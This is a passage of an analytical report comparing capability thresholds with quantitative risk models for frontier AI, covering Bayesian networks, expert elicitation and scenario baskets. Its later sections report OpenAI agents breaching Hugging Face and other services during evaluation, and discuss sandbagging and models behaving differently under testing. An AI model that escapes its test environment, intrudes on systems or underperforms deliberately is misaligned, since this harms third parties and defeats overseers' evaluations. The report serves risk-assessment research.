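| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | "Severe", with no figure | Any high-impact attack |

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to a risk threshold. It uses the term "expected harm", so someone applying it has to think about how often attacks would happen and how much damage they would do. But it gives no figure for "severe", so two careful analysts could agree on an estimate of $5 billion and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

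Like a basket of risk models, each of these thresholds covers more than one path to harm, but it combines the paths differently. OpenAI's "Critical" level applies if an AI model can do either of two things, and the harms are not added together. An AI model that falls just short on both would stay below the level, even if its combined harm were greater than that of a model that narrowly passes one test. Adding risks across scenarios would catch this case if the estimates were good enough to add.

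Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI has also written the most about who makes these decisions. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership can reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

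OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safety process again, this time stage by stage. During research, staff contain the model in isolated environments. When they begin to use it internally, they test its alignment and monitor it closely. Once it has outside users, they guard against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. Each stage exposes the model to more people and systems, so the same abilities bring more risk. The process therefore does account for exposure, one of the main inputs to a risk model, by attaching different safeguards to different stages.

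OpenAI's rules do include an amount of harm in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company adopted to meet its legal duties. The framework uses the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law on frontier AI, which includes the figure of $1 billion for a single incident. The figure determines which outcomes count as catastrophic, but it does not set the probability at which a model becomes unacceptable.

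Anthropic's thresholds have changed more. Its entry in the table was out of date within weeks, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the cyber category and introduced Risk Reports. These reports would be a natural place for a numerical estimate, since they cover the risk from a model with its safeguards in place. Anthropic still decides by capability for biological and chemical weapons, with a threshold called CB-1 and a more demanding one, CB-2, for novel weapons.

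### Astra and Opus 5.5

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it acted before it was certain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. If the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

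OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on 1 September. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

A risk estimate would probably not have changed the decision to add safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts had put the expected harm from unrestricted access to such a model at $40 billion a year, but thought the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The regulator's limit is $1 billion. Even the lowest estimate, $4 billion, is four times the limit, so every estimate in the range would support adding safeguards. The capability finding led to the same decision sooner and with less argument.

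The estimate would have mattered when OpenAI next decided how strong the safeguards had to be. If the estimated harm was $4 billion, the safeguards could let through 25% of it and still meet the limit. At $40 billion they could let through 2.5%, and at $400 billion only 0.25%. A model could be designated "Critical" in all three cases, so OpenAI could not work out from the designation alone how much to spend on monitoring or how many customers to admit.

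A capability threshold can also apply before a model is released. OpenAI tightened its controls partly because another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A risk model of criminals misusing a released product would have included no harm from an AI model that only OpenAI's staff could use. Analysts could add a scenario for accidents during training, but they would have to think of it first. A rule to secure any model with a given ability covers accidents that nobody has modelled.

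Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5, also in September 2026, was a closer call. The company found that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A risk estimate would have been harder to produce for Opus 5.5 than for Astra because of the lack of past attacks to check it against.

Even a rough calculation could have helped to interpret the result, however. Two AI models could both fall short of CB-2 even if one added 100 times as many expected deaths as the other. For example, one might raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in a million, which adds one expected death a year, while the other raises it by one in 10,000, which adds 100. The order of the thresholds can also be misleading. If an AI model helps thousands of people to make a known weapon and only a handful to make a novel one, most of the expected harm could come from the known weapon. A developer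 that looked only at the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, would then overlook the larger risk.

### What a capability threshold leaves unsaid

SaferAI objects that every capability threshold contains an unstated judgement about acceptable risk, and the Forum's own survey of cyber thresholds supports this. Several developers set their threshold at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help to attackers, and the Forum accepts that each developer must use its own judgement about how much help that is. It suggests that the industry agree on a definition, but the reasons for choosing one definition over another would presumably concern harm.

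Ordinal scores do not remove the problem, because they rank things without measuring the distance between them. Microsoft grades cyber capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and the Forum's November 2026 draft scale for rating jailbreaks is also ordinal. Staff can use such a scale to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but not to determine whether three jailbreaks at one level are worse than one at the next level up, or whether fixing all of them would bring expected harm under a limit.

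The meaning of a capability threshold can also change while the AI model stays the same. OpenAI's written standard for "Critical" requires a model to work "without human intervention", whereas its September announcement described Astra as working "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs a person's help twice in a long attack would fit the second description but not the first. The announcement may only have been a plain-language summary. In this case the looser reading led to more safeguards, but a later ambiguity could lead to fewer.

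Developers have also reserved the right to relax their requirements. OpenAI may do so if a competitor has released a comparable system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. In the 2025 version that the Forum reviewed, Google DeepMind's framework made its protocols partly dependent on whether other companies adopted similar ones. These clauses address a real problem, because one company's restraint achieves less if people can get the same help elsewhere. But they also mean that the same test result can require weaker safeguards when other companies are less careful.

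Companies can also rewrite whole frameworks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023. Experience with real models should improve the rules, and OpenAI was applying tougher safeguards at the time. But if a company revises a limit just as its product reaches that limit, it needs to show that the product did not influence the revision.

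The most serious weakness of capability thresholds is that they specify when a developer should add safeguards but not when those safeguards are good enough. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents a safety case as the aspiration for this documentation, and acknowledges the difficulty of making such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. Until they are, the judgement that a safeguard "sufficiently minimizes" risk depends heavily on who makes it.

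### Numbers can bend too

Defenders of current practice can reply that a risk estimate would be just as easy to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that the uncertainty of the process lets them do it with "an added veneer of plausibility". If a company multiplied four inputs to get its estimate, lowering each by 10% would reduce the result by 34%, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.66, and no single change would look unreasonable. An estimate of $140 million would fall to $92 million, below a limit of $100 million.

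Koessler and colleagues suggest several ways to make this harder. Companies could use outside assessors and have different people estimate each step of an attack so that nobody controls the final result. Regulators could also produce their own estimates. These precautions would also help with capability thresholds, so they do not settle which kind of threshold is better.

Numerical risk estimates do have the advantage of being easier to challenge. If a company lowers its estimate, a critic with access to the calculation can find the input that changed and ask for evidence. The critic may have nothing comparable to inspect when a company decides that an AI model's help to attackers is no longer "significant". This advantage is lost if the company publishes only the final figure, and it is small if every input is a guess.

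Capability scores can be just as hard to check. OpenAI later proposed that developers share a set of capability limits and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wanted to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well an AI model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the improvement that comes from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores but calculated them with internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

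## The case for a single network or a direct expert estimate

A regulator can get a number for risk without using a set of scenarios. Analysts could connect the main causes of harm in a whole domain, such as cyberattacks, in one Bayesian network. They could also describe an AI model to experts and ask how much harm they expect it to do. With either approach, analysts would not have to extrapolate from a few scenarios to a whole category of risk.

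### How a network produces a probability

The University of California, Berkeley report *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to measure cyber risk against a threshold. Each node in a network is an uncertain quantity with a few possible states. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a table at each node gives the probability of each state for every combination of its causes' states.

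Their example diagram ends with an employee who either opens a malicious email or doesn't. The causes include the AI's command of language and the employer's email filter. A version with just two causes and invented numbers shows the mechanics:

| Message | Filter | Chance that the employee opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Weak | 50% |
| Convincing | Strong | 10% |
| Clumsy | Weak | 12% |
| Clumsy | Strong | 2% |

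Suppose 60% of messages are convincing and 30% of employers have weak filters. Weighting each row by how often it occurs gives the overall chance:

(0.6 × 0.3 × 0.50) + (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.10) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.12) + (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.02) = 15.2%

If a test then shows that a new AI model always writes convincing messages, the chance rises to 22%. The calculation also works backwards. If an employee has opened a malicious email from the original mix of messages and nobody has checked the filter, the probability that the filter was weak rises from 30% to 69%, because most of the malicious emails that employees open have passed through weak filters.

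Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues would start from expert judgement and count each opinion as a certain number of observed cases. Suppose an expert thinks that 20% of attacks succeed, and the analyst counts this as 50 cases with 10 successes. If 30 of the next 50 real attacks succeed, the estimate rises to 40 out of 100, or 40%. If the analyst had instead counted the opinion as 500 cases with 100 successes, the estimate would have risen to only about 24%. The weight depends on the expert's confidence, so an overconfident expert would make the estimate adjust more slowly to new data.

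### The phishing case study

The Berkeley case study begins with a qualitative threshold, which an AI model would cross by changing attackers' methods so much that defences fall behind, or by changing the threat rapidly or dramatically. Jackson and colleagues break this threshold down into types of attack and choose social engineering, which means tricking people into giving attackers what they want. Within social engineering, they focus on phishing and collect evidence on four ways AI could change it and on how defenders can respond.

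| Variable | Some of the evidence | What an analyst would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic content | Popular chatbots imitated well-known brands without any jailbreak | How often criminals' real messages reach this quality |
| Targeting | An automated system got 54% of people to click, as many as human experts did, against 12% for ordinary phishing | The click rate after filters and staff training |
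| Automation | Building a basic phishing page with ChatGPT took 29 seconds on average, and 31.25% of attempts worked | Results for current AI models |
| Volume | Recorded attacks rose from 274,681 in one quarter of 2020 to 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025 | How much of the rise AI caused |
| Countermeasures | Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms | How many organisations use such a detector |

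None of these findings is a probability that an analyst could put straight into the network. The click rates come closest, suggesting that AI makes a message 4.5 times as effective, but that ratio would hold for real victims only if filters and wary staff stopped the same fraction of both kinds of message. The count of attacks starts more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and criminals had other reasons to send more phishing. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method yet exists for turning test results into probabilities.

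They suggest reading a threshold from the finished network by adding a final node with states such as "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable". Suppose the network gives these states probabilities of 40%, 35%, 20% and 5%. A regulator still has to decide what counts as intolerable and what probability of it to allow. If "Intolerable" means more than $1 billion of harm in a year, the 5% is an exceedance probability and is five times a limit of 1%. Without a defined amount, "Intolerable" is no clearer than "significant" help in developers' capability thresholds.

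The case study does not estimate a total loss. An analyst who knew the chance that an employee opens an email would also need the number of emails and the average loss from each one opened. Jackson and colleagues present the network as a method and don't claim to have measured the risk. They also think that society should decide what level of risk is intolerable, and that no statistical technique can settle this.

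### One large network or several

SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but builds a separate one for each scenario, as in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks*. The disagreement is therefore about how much to put into a single network. It is a mild disagreement, because the Berkeley report leaves open whether one extensive network or several would work best, and describes small and medium-sized networks as the likely starting point for researchers.

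A large network is most useful when several kinds of harm share a cause. Suppose ransomware and bank fraud each have a 10% chance of causing $600 million of harm next year, and otherwise cause none. If the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that both occur and the total exceeds $1 billion. Now suppose both depend on whether the AI model can evade detection, and there is a 20% chance that it can. If it can, each harm has a 50% chance of occurring, and if it can't, neither occurs. Each harm still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%.

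Expected harm is $120 million either way, so the shared cause matters only for a limit on exceedance probability. Analysts using a basket of scenario models could link the models to account for the shared cause, but they would then have done much of the work of building a domain network.

The number of probabilities a network needs grows quickly as its nodes gain causes. A node with four states needs three numbers for each combination of its causes, because the four probabilities must sum to one. With two causes that also have four states each, the table needs 48 numbers, and with five it needs 3,072. No panel of experts will estimate that many numbers carefully, so analysts have to use fewer states, drop causes or fill in the table with a formula.

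*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. The paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, and Murray and other SaferAI researchers co-wrote it, so supporters of both methods took part. According to the paper, scenario models are more specific about how an attack unfolds, and they estimate a quantity such as yearly damage. A developer can use them to find the step at which attackers fail most often. The Berkeley approach focuses on how abilities, attackers and defences interact across a domain, and aims to estimate the probability of crossing a threshold. Its networks can include defensive measures as nodes, but a standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop in which attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

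The paper does not favor either method. Participants largely agreed that the field will need several models, partly because a model designed to show whether an AI system has crossed a threshold may be poor at showing which safeguard works best. Many also doubted that more detail would help while data are sparse. However, the paper compares the methods' designs and does not test them by having both estimate the same risk.

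Networks and Monte Carlo simulation can both work without much data, but both then depend on experts. Murray and colleagues, for example, run their Monte Carlo simulation on ranges that experts supply. The Berkeley report by Jackson and colleagues objects that Monte Carlo simulation typically requires historical data, which is therefore a weak argument for networks.

### Asking for the total

If the numbers come from experts anyway, an organiser could tell them everything known about a new AI model and ask how much damage they expect it to do in a year.

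A direct estimate is attractive mainly because experts can allow for reactions that a fixed model omits. In the earlier ransomware example, 3% of attempts succeeded and criminals with AI did $135 million of damage a year. Suppose the profits attract more criminals and the number of attempts doubles. The damage doubles to $270 million if firms don't respond, but falls to $90 million if they improve their backups and the success rate drops to 1%. The fixed model gives $135 million in both cases.

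There are many such reactions. Governments might step in after heavy losses, criminals might run out of easy targets, and defenders might use the same AI model to find flaws in their own software, though they could be slow to fix them. An expert can roughly weigh all of this without modeling each possibility separately. Analysts could add the reactions to a risk model, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that the extra quantities can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them.

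Asking experts directly for the total can also expose disagreement that questions about individual inputs hide. Three experts might agree on every input to the ransomware calculation, which would then give $135 million, but answer $40 million, $135 million and $600 million when the organiser asks each for the total. They would evidently disagree about something the model leaves out. An organiser who asked only about the inputs would wrongly report that the experts agreed on the total.

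But experts can also give different totals because they understand the question differently. One might consider small firms in a single country and another small firms worldwide, or one might count lost business and another only ransoms. Experts are less likely to interpret a narrow question differently when it fixes the actor, target and step, and in SaferAI's experience such questions are easier to answer. The answers also show which step contributes most to the risk, which helps a developer decide where to put safeguards in a way that a total of $135 million alone does not.

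An organiser can use both kinds of question by asking each expert for a total first, then for the inputs, and then showing them the total their inputs imply. An expert who said $400 million, but whose inputs multiply to $135 million, would have to explain the difference. They might expect criminals to triple their attempts, which is a reaction the analysts can add to the model, or they might have misunderstood the question and pictured larger firms.

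### Whether smaller questions give better answers

Splitting a question into parts can make the answer more or less accurate, depending on how the errors are related. Suppose an expert's direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 10, and the expert can instead estimate four inputs, each typically wrong by a factor of 2, and multiply them. If the four errors are independent, some will usually offset others, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 4, which is better than the direct estimate. If all four errors are in the same direction, perhaps because the expert overrates AI in general, the product will be wrong by a factor of 16 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), which is worse.

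Older research offers some support for splitting. The textbook *Uncertain Judgements* (O'Hagan et al., 2006) cites studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence that more detailed questions produce better estimates. Those studies are decades older than frontier AI models. They also give little reassurance about an incomplete model, because better estimates of the listed inputs cannot make up for an important missing one.

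### A direct estimate for biology

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, to estimate directly the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

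The experts' answers are exceedance probabilities, which is the form a risk threshold requires and which SaferAI's simulation does not produce for a single year. The answers also quantify the effect of safeguards, so a direct estimate can give some guidance on mitigation if the organiser asks the right conditional questions.

Most of the experts had expected AI to match the virologists around 2030 or later, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, before the Institute published its results. The experts had badly misjudged the speed of AI progress, though this error was not about epidemics. Taken literally, their answers meant that the risk without new safeguards was already 1.5%. They might not have accepted that, because those who expected this test result in the 2030s were probably imagining an AI model with many other abilities that o3 lacked, and their 1.5% estimate may have included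 the risk from those abilities.

The epidemic forecasts will be much harder to check. A decade without such an epidemic has a probability of about 97% if the yearly chance is 0.3%, and about 86% if it is 1.5%, so observing one would hardly favour either figure over the other.

### What the laboratory trial can test

A trial can test a smaller claim much sooner. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks modelled on viral genetics. The group without AI could use the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it.

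With so few successes, the true effect could be quite different from the measured one. A standard calculation gives a 95% range from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. A 7-point rise from a base of 6.6% would roughly double the success rate, so the trial does not rule out that AI helped. When Hong and colleagues pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 included 1, which would mean no effect.

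The result does bear on Righetti and Halstead's example, in which AI adds ten percentage points to the share of undergraduates who can synthesise a dangerous pathogen. A gain that large looks unlikely for novices using mid-2025 AI models, at least on these tasks. The trial does not show how much newer AI models help, or how much any AI model helps people with laboratory experience.

It also doesn't refute the fivefold increase in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. The experts estimated the chance of an epidemic, which depends on how many people try and how skilled they are, as well as how often novices succeed. The risk could rise fivefold because AI helps a few trained biologists, even if it does almost nothing for novices.

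This is a practical argument for risk models with separate inputs. An analyst whose model includes the success rate of novices can compare that input with the trial's result and correct it, whereas someone who has only a total of 1.5% has no specific input to correct. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends using randomised trials to test components of a model when nobody can test the whole.

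### The reactor precedent

The nuclear precedent that SaferAI cites began in 1975 with the NRC's Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a disaster. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with an initial failure and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building then fails one time in 10, so radiation escapes once in a million reactor-years.

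Critics attacked the study, and a review panel concluded that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew part of its support. But the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had worried about. In March 1979 a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Regulators returned to the method and improved it, and today's limits on core damage rely on it.

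This history shows that a model can estimate total risk unreliably and still help people identify the right dangers. It gives less support for basing a limit on a first attempt. The NRC did not adopt its safety goals until 1986, eleven years after the study. By then, engineers had argued over the estimates and collected more data.

Reactors are also easier to model. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, so they can combine observed rates into an estimate for an accident that nobody has seen. This modelling adds a great deal, much more than multiplying the inputs in a model of AI misuse, many of which are themselves expert guesses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also argues that reactor methods assume people can identify most types of failure in advance, whereas a general-purpose AI system can fail, or help someone do harm, in ways that nobody has listed.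 The paper describes one adaptation, by Wisakanto and colleagues, that gives bands of risk instead of precise probabilities and records the assumptions behind each.

Direct estimates have the same problem. An expert who has never thought of a type of attack cannot judge how likely it is. The expert can only raise the total to allow for surprises, and a regulator using scenario models can allow for them too by reserving part of the limit.

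### What a fair comparison would look like

A fair test would give each method the same question, the same information and the same amount of expert time. The benchmark tasks that Murray and colleagues gave their experts are a limited description of what an AI model can do. If another group used the model for a week before estimating a total, better answers from that group would be weak evidence that asking for a total is the better method.

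The organiser could start with a common crime, such as ransomware, and ask experts to forecast the total losses it will cause small firms in one country over the next 12 months. Experts would be randomly assigned to three groups. One would supply the inputs to a basket of scenario models, another would fill in the tables of a domain network, and the third would estimate only the total. The basket group would have to scale its scenarios up to cover all small firms, so any error in the scenario shares would rightly count against it. The organiser should also include a simple projection of past losses, because a method that is no more accurate than that projection is not worth using.

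A single year's losses would not be enough, since a poor method can be right once by luck. Across 20 such questions, the true answer should fall outside a well-judged 90% range about twice. A group whose ranges missed eight times would be badly overconfident, even if its central estimates were the closest. The groups could also predict which of several defences would reduce losses the most, because a regulator may care more about that than about the exact total.

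Researchers could begin with past events, which takes less work. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a network containing only earlier data would have predicted known cases of AI-assisted hacking. A fair check should include quiet months as well as months with attacks, because otherwise a method that always predicts an attack would score best. The people who build the network will also know what happened, and it is hard to keep that knowledge from influencing their choices.

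Even a good test would score forecasts of total losses, not of uplift, because nobody can observe the same year without AI. As criminals use AI more routinely, it also becomes harder to find attacks that show what the baseline would have been. Randomised trials can measure uplift on single steps. For biological weapons, there are almost no attacks to count, so forecasts could be scored only on those steps, and experts who estimate totals directly would have to forecast the trial results too.

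## Whether a few scenarios can stand for the whole risk

Murray and colleagues gave up on estimating total risk because experts could credibly estimate only narrow scenarios. Time is also an obstacle, since one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the area of risk. At a month each, a single panel would need almost 47 years to work through all 560 combinations of attacker, target and method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* doesn't claim that its nine risk models add up to total cyber risk.

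Jackson and colleagues explain in their workshop paper that if the modelled scenarios are only a fraction of the risk, the total is closer to a lower bound. A lower bound can help a developer compare safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring an AI model safe. They add that nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough.

SaferAI's remedy is to relate each scenario to the category it represents, so the result depends on the scenario share.

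### How much depends on one share

In the earlier allocation example, the power-grid scenario added $30 million a year and accounted for 10% of its category. The table varies that share and holds everything else constant, including the $750 million available for the three categories.

| Power-grid share | Infrastructure estimate ($m) | Total ($m) | Required cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 1,100 | 31.8% |
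| 10% | 300 | 800 | 6.25% |
| 12% | 250 | 750 | None |
| 20% | 150 | 650 | None |

With a share of 12%, the AI model meets the limit, but with a share of 5%, the developer has to prevent almost a third of the added harm. Few experts could confidently tell those two shares apart. An error in the share also changes the limits for the other scenarios. With proportional cuts, a power-grid share of 5% lowers the limit for the ransomware scenario from $56.25 million to $40.9 million, even though the evidence about ransomware hasn't changed.

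Using a best guess for the share also makes the total too low on average. Suppose the true share is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The average share is 10%, which gives $300 million. But a 5% share gives $600 million and a 15% share gives $200 million, so the expected harm is $400 million. Analysts should therefore put the whole range of plausible shares into the simulation.

### What data could fix a share

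Insurance claims, police reports and incident databases could show what fraction of past ransomware losses fell on small firms. But these records have large gaps because victims often keep attacks quiet, and Jackson and colleagues report that damage figures vary widely between sources. The records also rarely show whether the attackers used AI, which matters because the fraction has to describe the harm that AI adds.

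This distinction seems to matter in the nine cyber risk models. With the AI systems of late 2025, estimated losses from ransomware rose above the baseline for small firms but fell below it for large ones. The fall may not be real, because SaferAI had an AI model play the experts who made these estimates, and its ranges were often narrower than those in the baseline, which lowered the average. But if AI helps attackers much more against small firms, scaling up the small-firm scenario by its share of past losses would greatly overstate the harm to the whole category.

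Analysts could also estimate a share by drawing, say, 30 of the 560 combinations at random and asking experts roughly how much harm AI adds in each. If the average were $2 million, all 560 would come to about $1,120 million, and a basket worth $140 million would cover an eighth of that. But a few combinations may account for most of the harm, and a random sample of 30 has only about a 5% chance of including any particular one. Analysts would therefore have to sample more heavily from the combinations they most suspect of adding large harm, and correct for that afterwards.

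There are few past losses to count for attacks on power grids and almost none for biological weapons, so those shares would be expert guesses. If AI makes new kinds of attack possible, a share based on past losses will be too high because it leaves them out, and the category estimate will be too low. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they favoured historically common scenarios, though they added a few novel elements.

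### Errors within a scenario

Even if the share were known exactly, using it to scale up the scenario estimate would also scale up any errors in that estimate. The ransomware example from the start, with 9,000 attempts a year, a 3% success rate and $500,000 of damage per success, gives an idea of how large those errors could be. The corrections below are invented.

*Unlisted methods* make the estimate too low. Suppose the analysts list two ways to break in, with success rates of 6% and 5%. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.94 × 0.95), or 10.7%. Modellers can add a "leak" term for methods that nobody listed. If those succeed 3% of the time, the chance of a break-in rises to 13.4%, and expected harm rises by 25%. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity. The omission matters less where they ask experts about a whole step, because the experts can then allow for every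 method they know of.

*Treating the number of attackers and their success rate as unrelated* also pushes the estimate down. Suppose AI is equally likely to help a lot, so that 80 groups attack with a 4% success rate, or a little, so that 40 groups attack with a 2% success rate. The averages are 60 groups and 3%, which give the earlier figure of $135 million. But the two cases give $240 million and $60 million, and their average is $150 million, or 11% more. SaferAI's simulation captures some of this link because each run takes all its inputs from one expert, and an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed. It misses the link within each expert's uncertainty. Adding that would be laborious, since the ransomware model for small firms has ten inputs and so 45 pairs that might be related.

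Assuming *fixed defences* raises the estimate. If firms responded halfway through the year and halved the attackers' success rate, the year's harm would be 25% lower. SaferAI's researchers left this response out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. That is a fair reason to make the correction small in the first months after a release, but a weaker one over a full year.

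Overlooking *rare extreme losses* makes the estimate too low, perhaps by more than everything else. Suppose one successful attack in 1,000 costs $1 billion and the rest cost $500,000. The average is then about $1.5 million, three times the estimate of an expert who pictured a typical attack. With 270 successes a year, a billion-dollar loss would happen about once every four years, and there is a 44% chance that three years of records would not contain one. The first three corrections nearly cancel (1.25 × 1.11 × 0.75 is about 1.04), so almost all the remaining error comes from these rare losses, which the analysts may never have seen.

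SaferAI's own results show some sign of this skew. In the one scenario that human experts estimated, nine of them in all, more than three quarters of the simulated results with AI were below the average, because a minority of very high ones pulled it up.

The cyber models also leave out safeguards. They represent attackers with full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, on the grounds that determined attackers can get around most restrictions. If safeguards prevented 30% of the added harm, an uplift of $95 million would fall to $66.5 million. The difference matters when a regulator judges a finished product with its safeguards in place.

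### Errors that every scenario shares

Adding more scenarios helps only if their errors are unrelated. Suppose the estimates for nine scenarios of equal size are each typically off by a third. If the errors are independent, some cancel and the total is typically off by about 11%, but if one cause produces all nine errors, the total is still off by a third.

Murray and colleagues give the example of evaluations that understate what an AI model can do. The testers may not have worked hard enough to bring out its abilities, or the model may have deliberately performed badly (sandbagging). A low score then lowers every estimate in the basket. In the earlier example, a benchmark score of 60% added $60 million to the ransomware scenario, and a score of 70% added $80 million. If a model scored 60% but could have scored 70%, the ransomware estimate would be a quarter too low. If the other estimates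 were also a quarter too low, the corrected total for the three categories would be $1,067 million instead of $800 million, and the required cut would be about 30% instead of 6.25%.

Analysts can represent this possibility as a separate uncertain quantity that feeds into every scenario. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tests missed important abilities, and that the harm would then be five times as high:

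(0.8 × $800 million) + (0.2 × $4,000 million) = $1,440 million

More than half of the expected harm now comes from the 20% chance that the tests were wrong. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such a failure to outweigh every other input. This probability is also hard to estimate, because the evidence would have to come from more tests, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that AI models may behave differently during testing.

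The cyber risk models could also share errors because eight of the nine use estimates from a single AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five specialists. If Claude underestimates how useful AI is to criminals, all eight estimates will be too low, and agreement among the five specialists will not reveal the error.

### The Hugging Face breach

In December 2025 Murray and colleagues defended their preference for familiar scenarios. Experts had told them that AI might bring new actors (such as an AI agent), targets and methods, but the team judged that scenarios involving these were probably "a fairly small part of the risk universe" over the next 12 months.

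Seven months later, an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, carrying out the intrusion from start to finish and gaining access to some internal datasets and several credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and did not yet know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the breach (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

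OpenAI says in its incident report that it was evaluating the models when the compromise occurred, on 11–13 July. OpenAI first detected suspicious activity on 19 July. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 actions by the agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets and a database. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that they also got into accounts at four other services.

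None of SaferAI's nine scenarios covers this. Their targets include information technology companies, like the one attacked here, but all nine scenarios have human attackers. A larger allowance for other cybercrime would not have accounted for it either, because no one had set out to commit this crime.

It is less clear whether this refutes the December judgement, which concerned the share of risk, because one event is better evidence of frequency than of harm. Suppose an analyst had been 80% confident that a developer's own agents would break into another company about once a decade, and 20% confident that they would do so about once a year. The chance of at least one break-in within 12 months is about 10% on the first view and 63% on the second. After one break-in, the analyst's confidence in the first view should fall from 80% to about 38%.

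If the breach had cost $50 million, an invented figure, that would be less than 0.1% of the $67.9 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues estimate a very capable AI model could add to cybercrime. Novel scenarios could therefore still be a small part of the risk as measured by realised losses, but that measure leaves out what might have happened. If one such breach in 200 led to $20 billion of damage, perhaps because the agents altered files that many other companies rely on, that would add $100 million to the expected harm of each breach. Nobody has good evidence for that probability, so the December judgement could still be right, but it looks much less reliable than it did.

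The breach shows that choosing scenarios by historical frequency can leave out a whole type of event. Analysts can now add it, for example by multiplying the number of evaluation runs a developer does by the chance that agents leave the test environment and by the average damage when they do. With 10,000 runs a year and a one-in-10,000 chance of escape per run, they would expect one escape a year.

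### Why loss of control fits poorly

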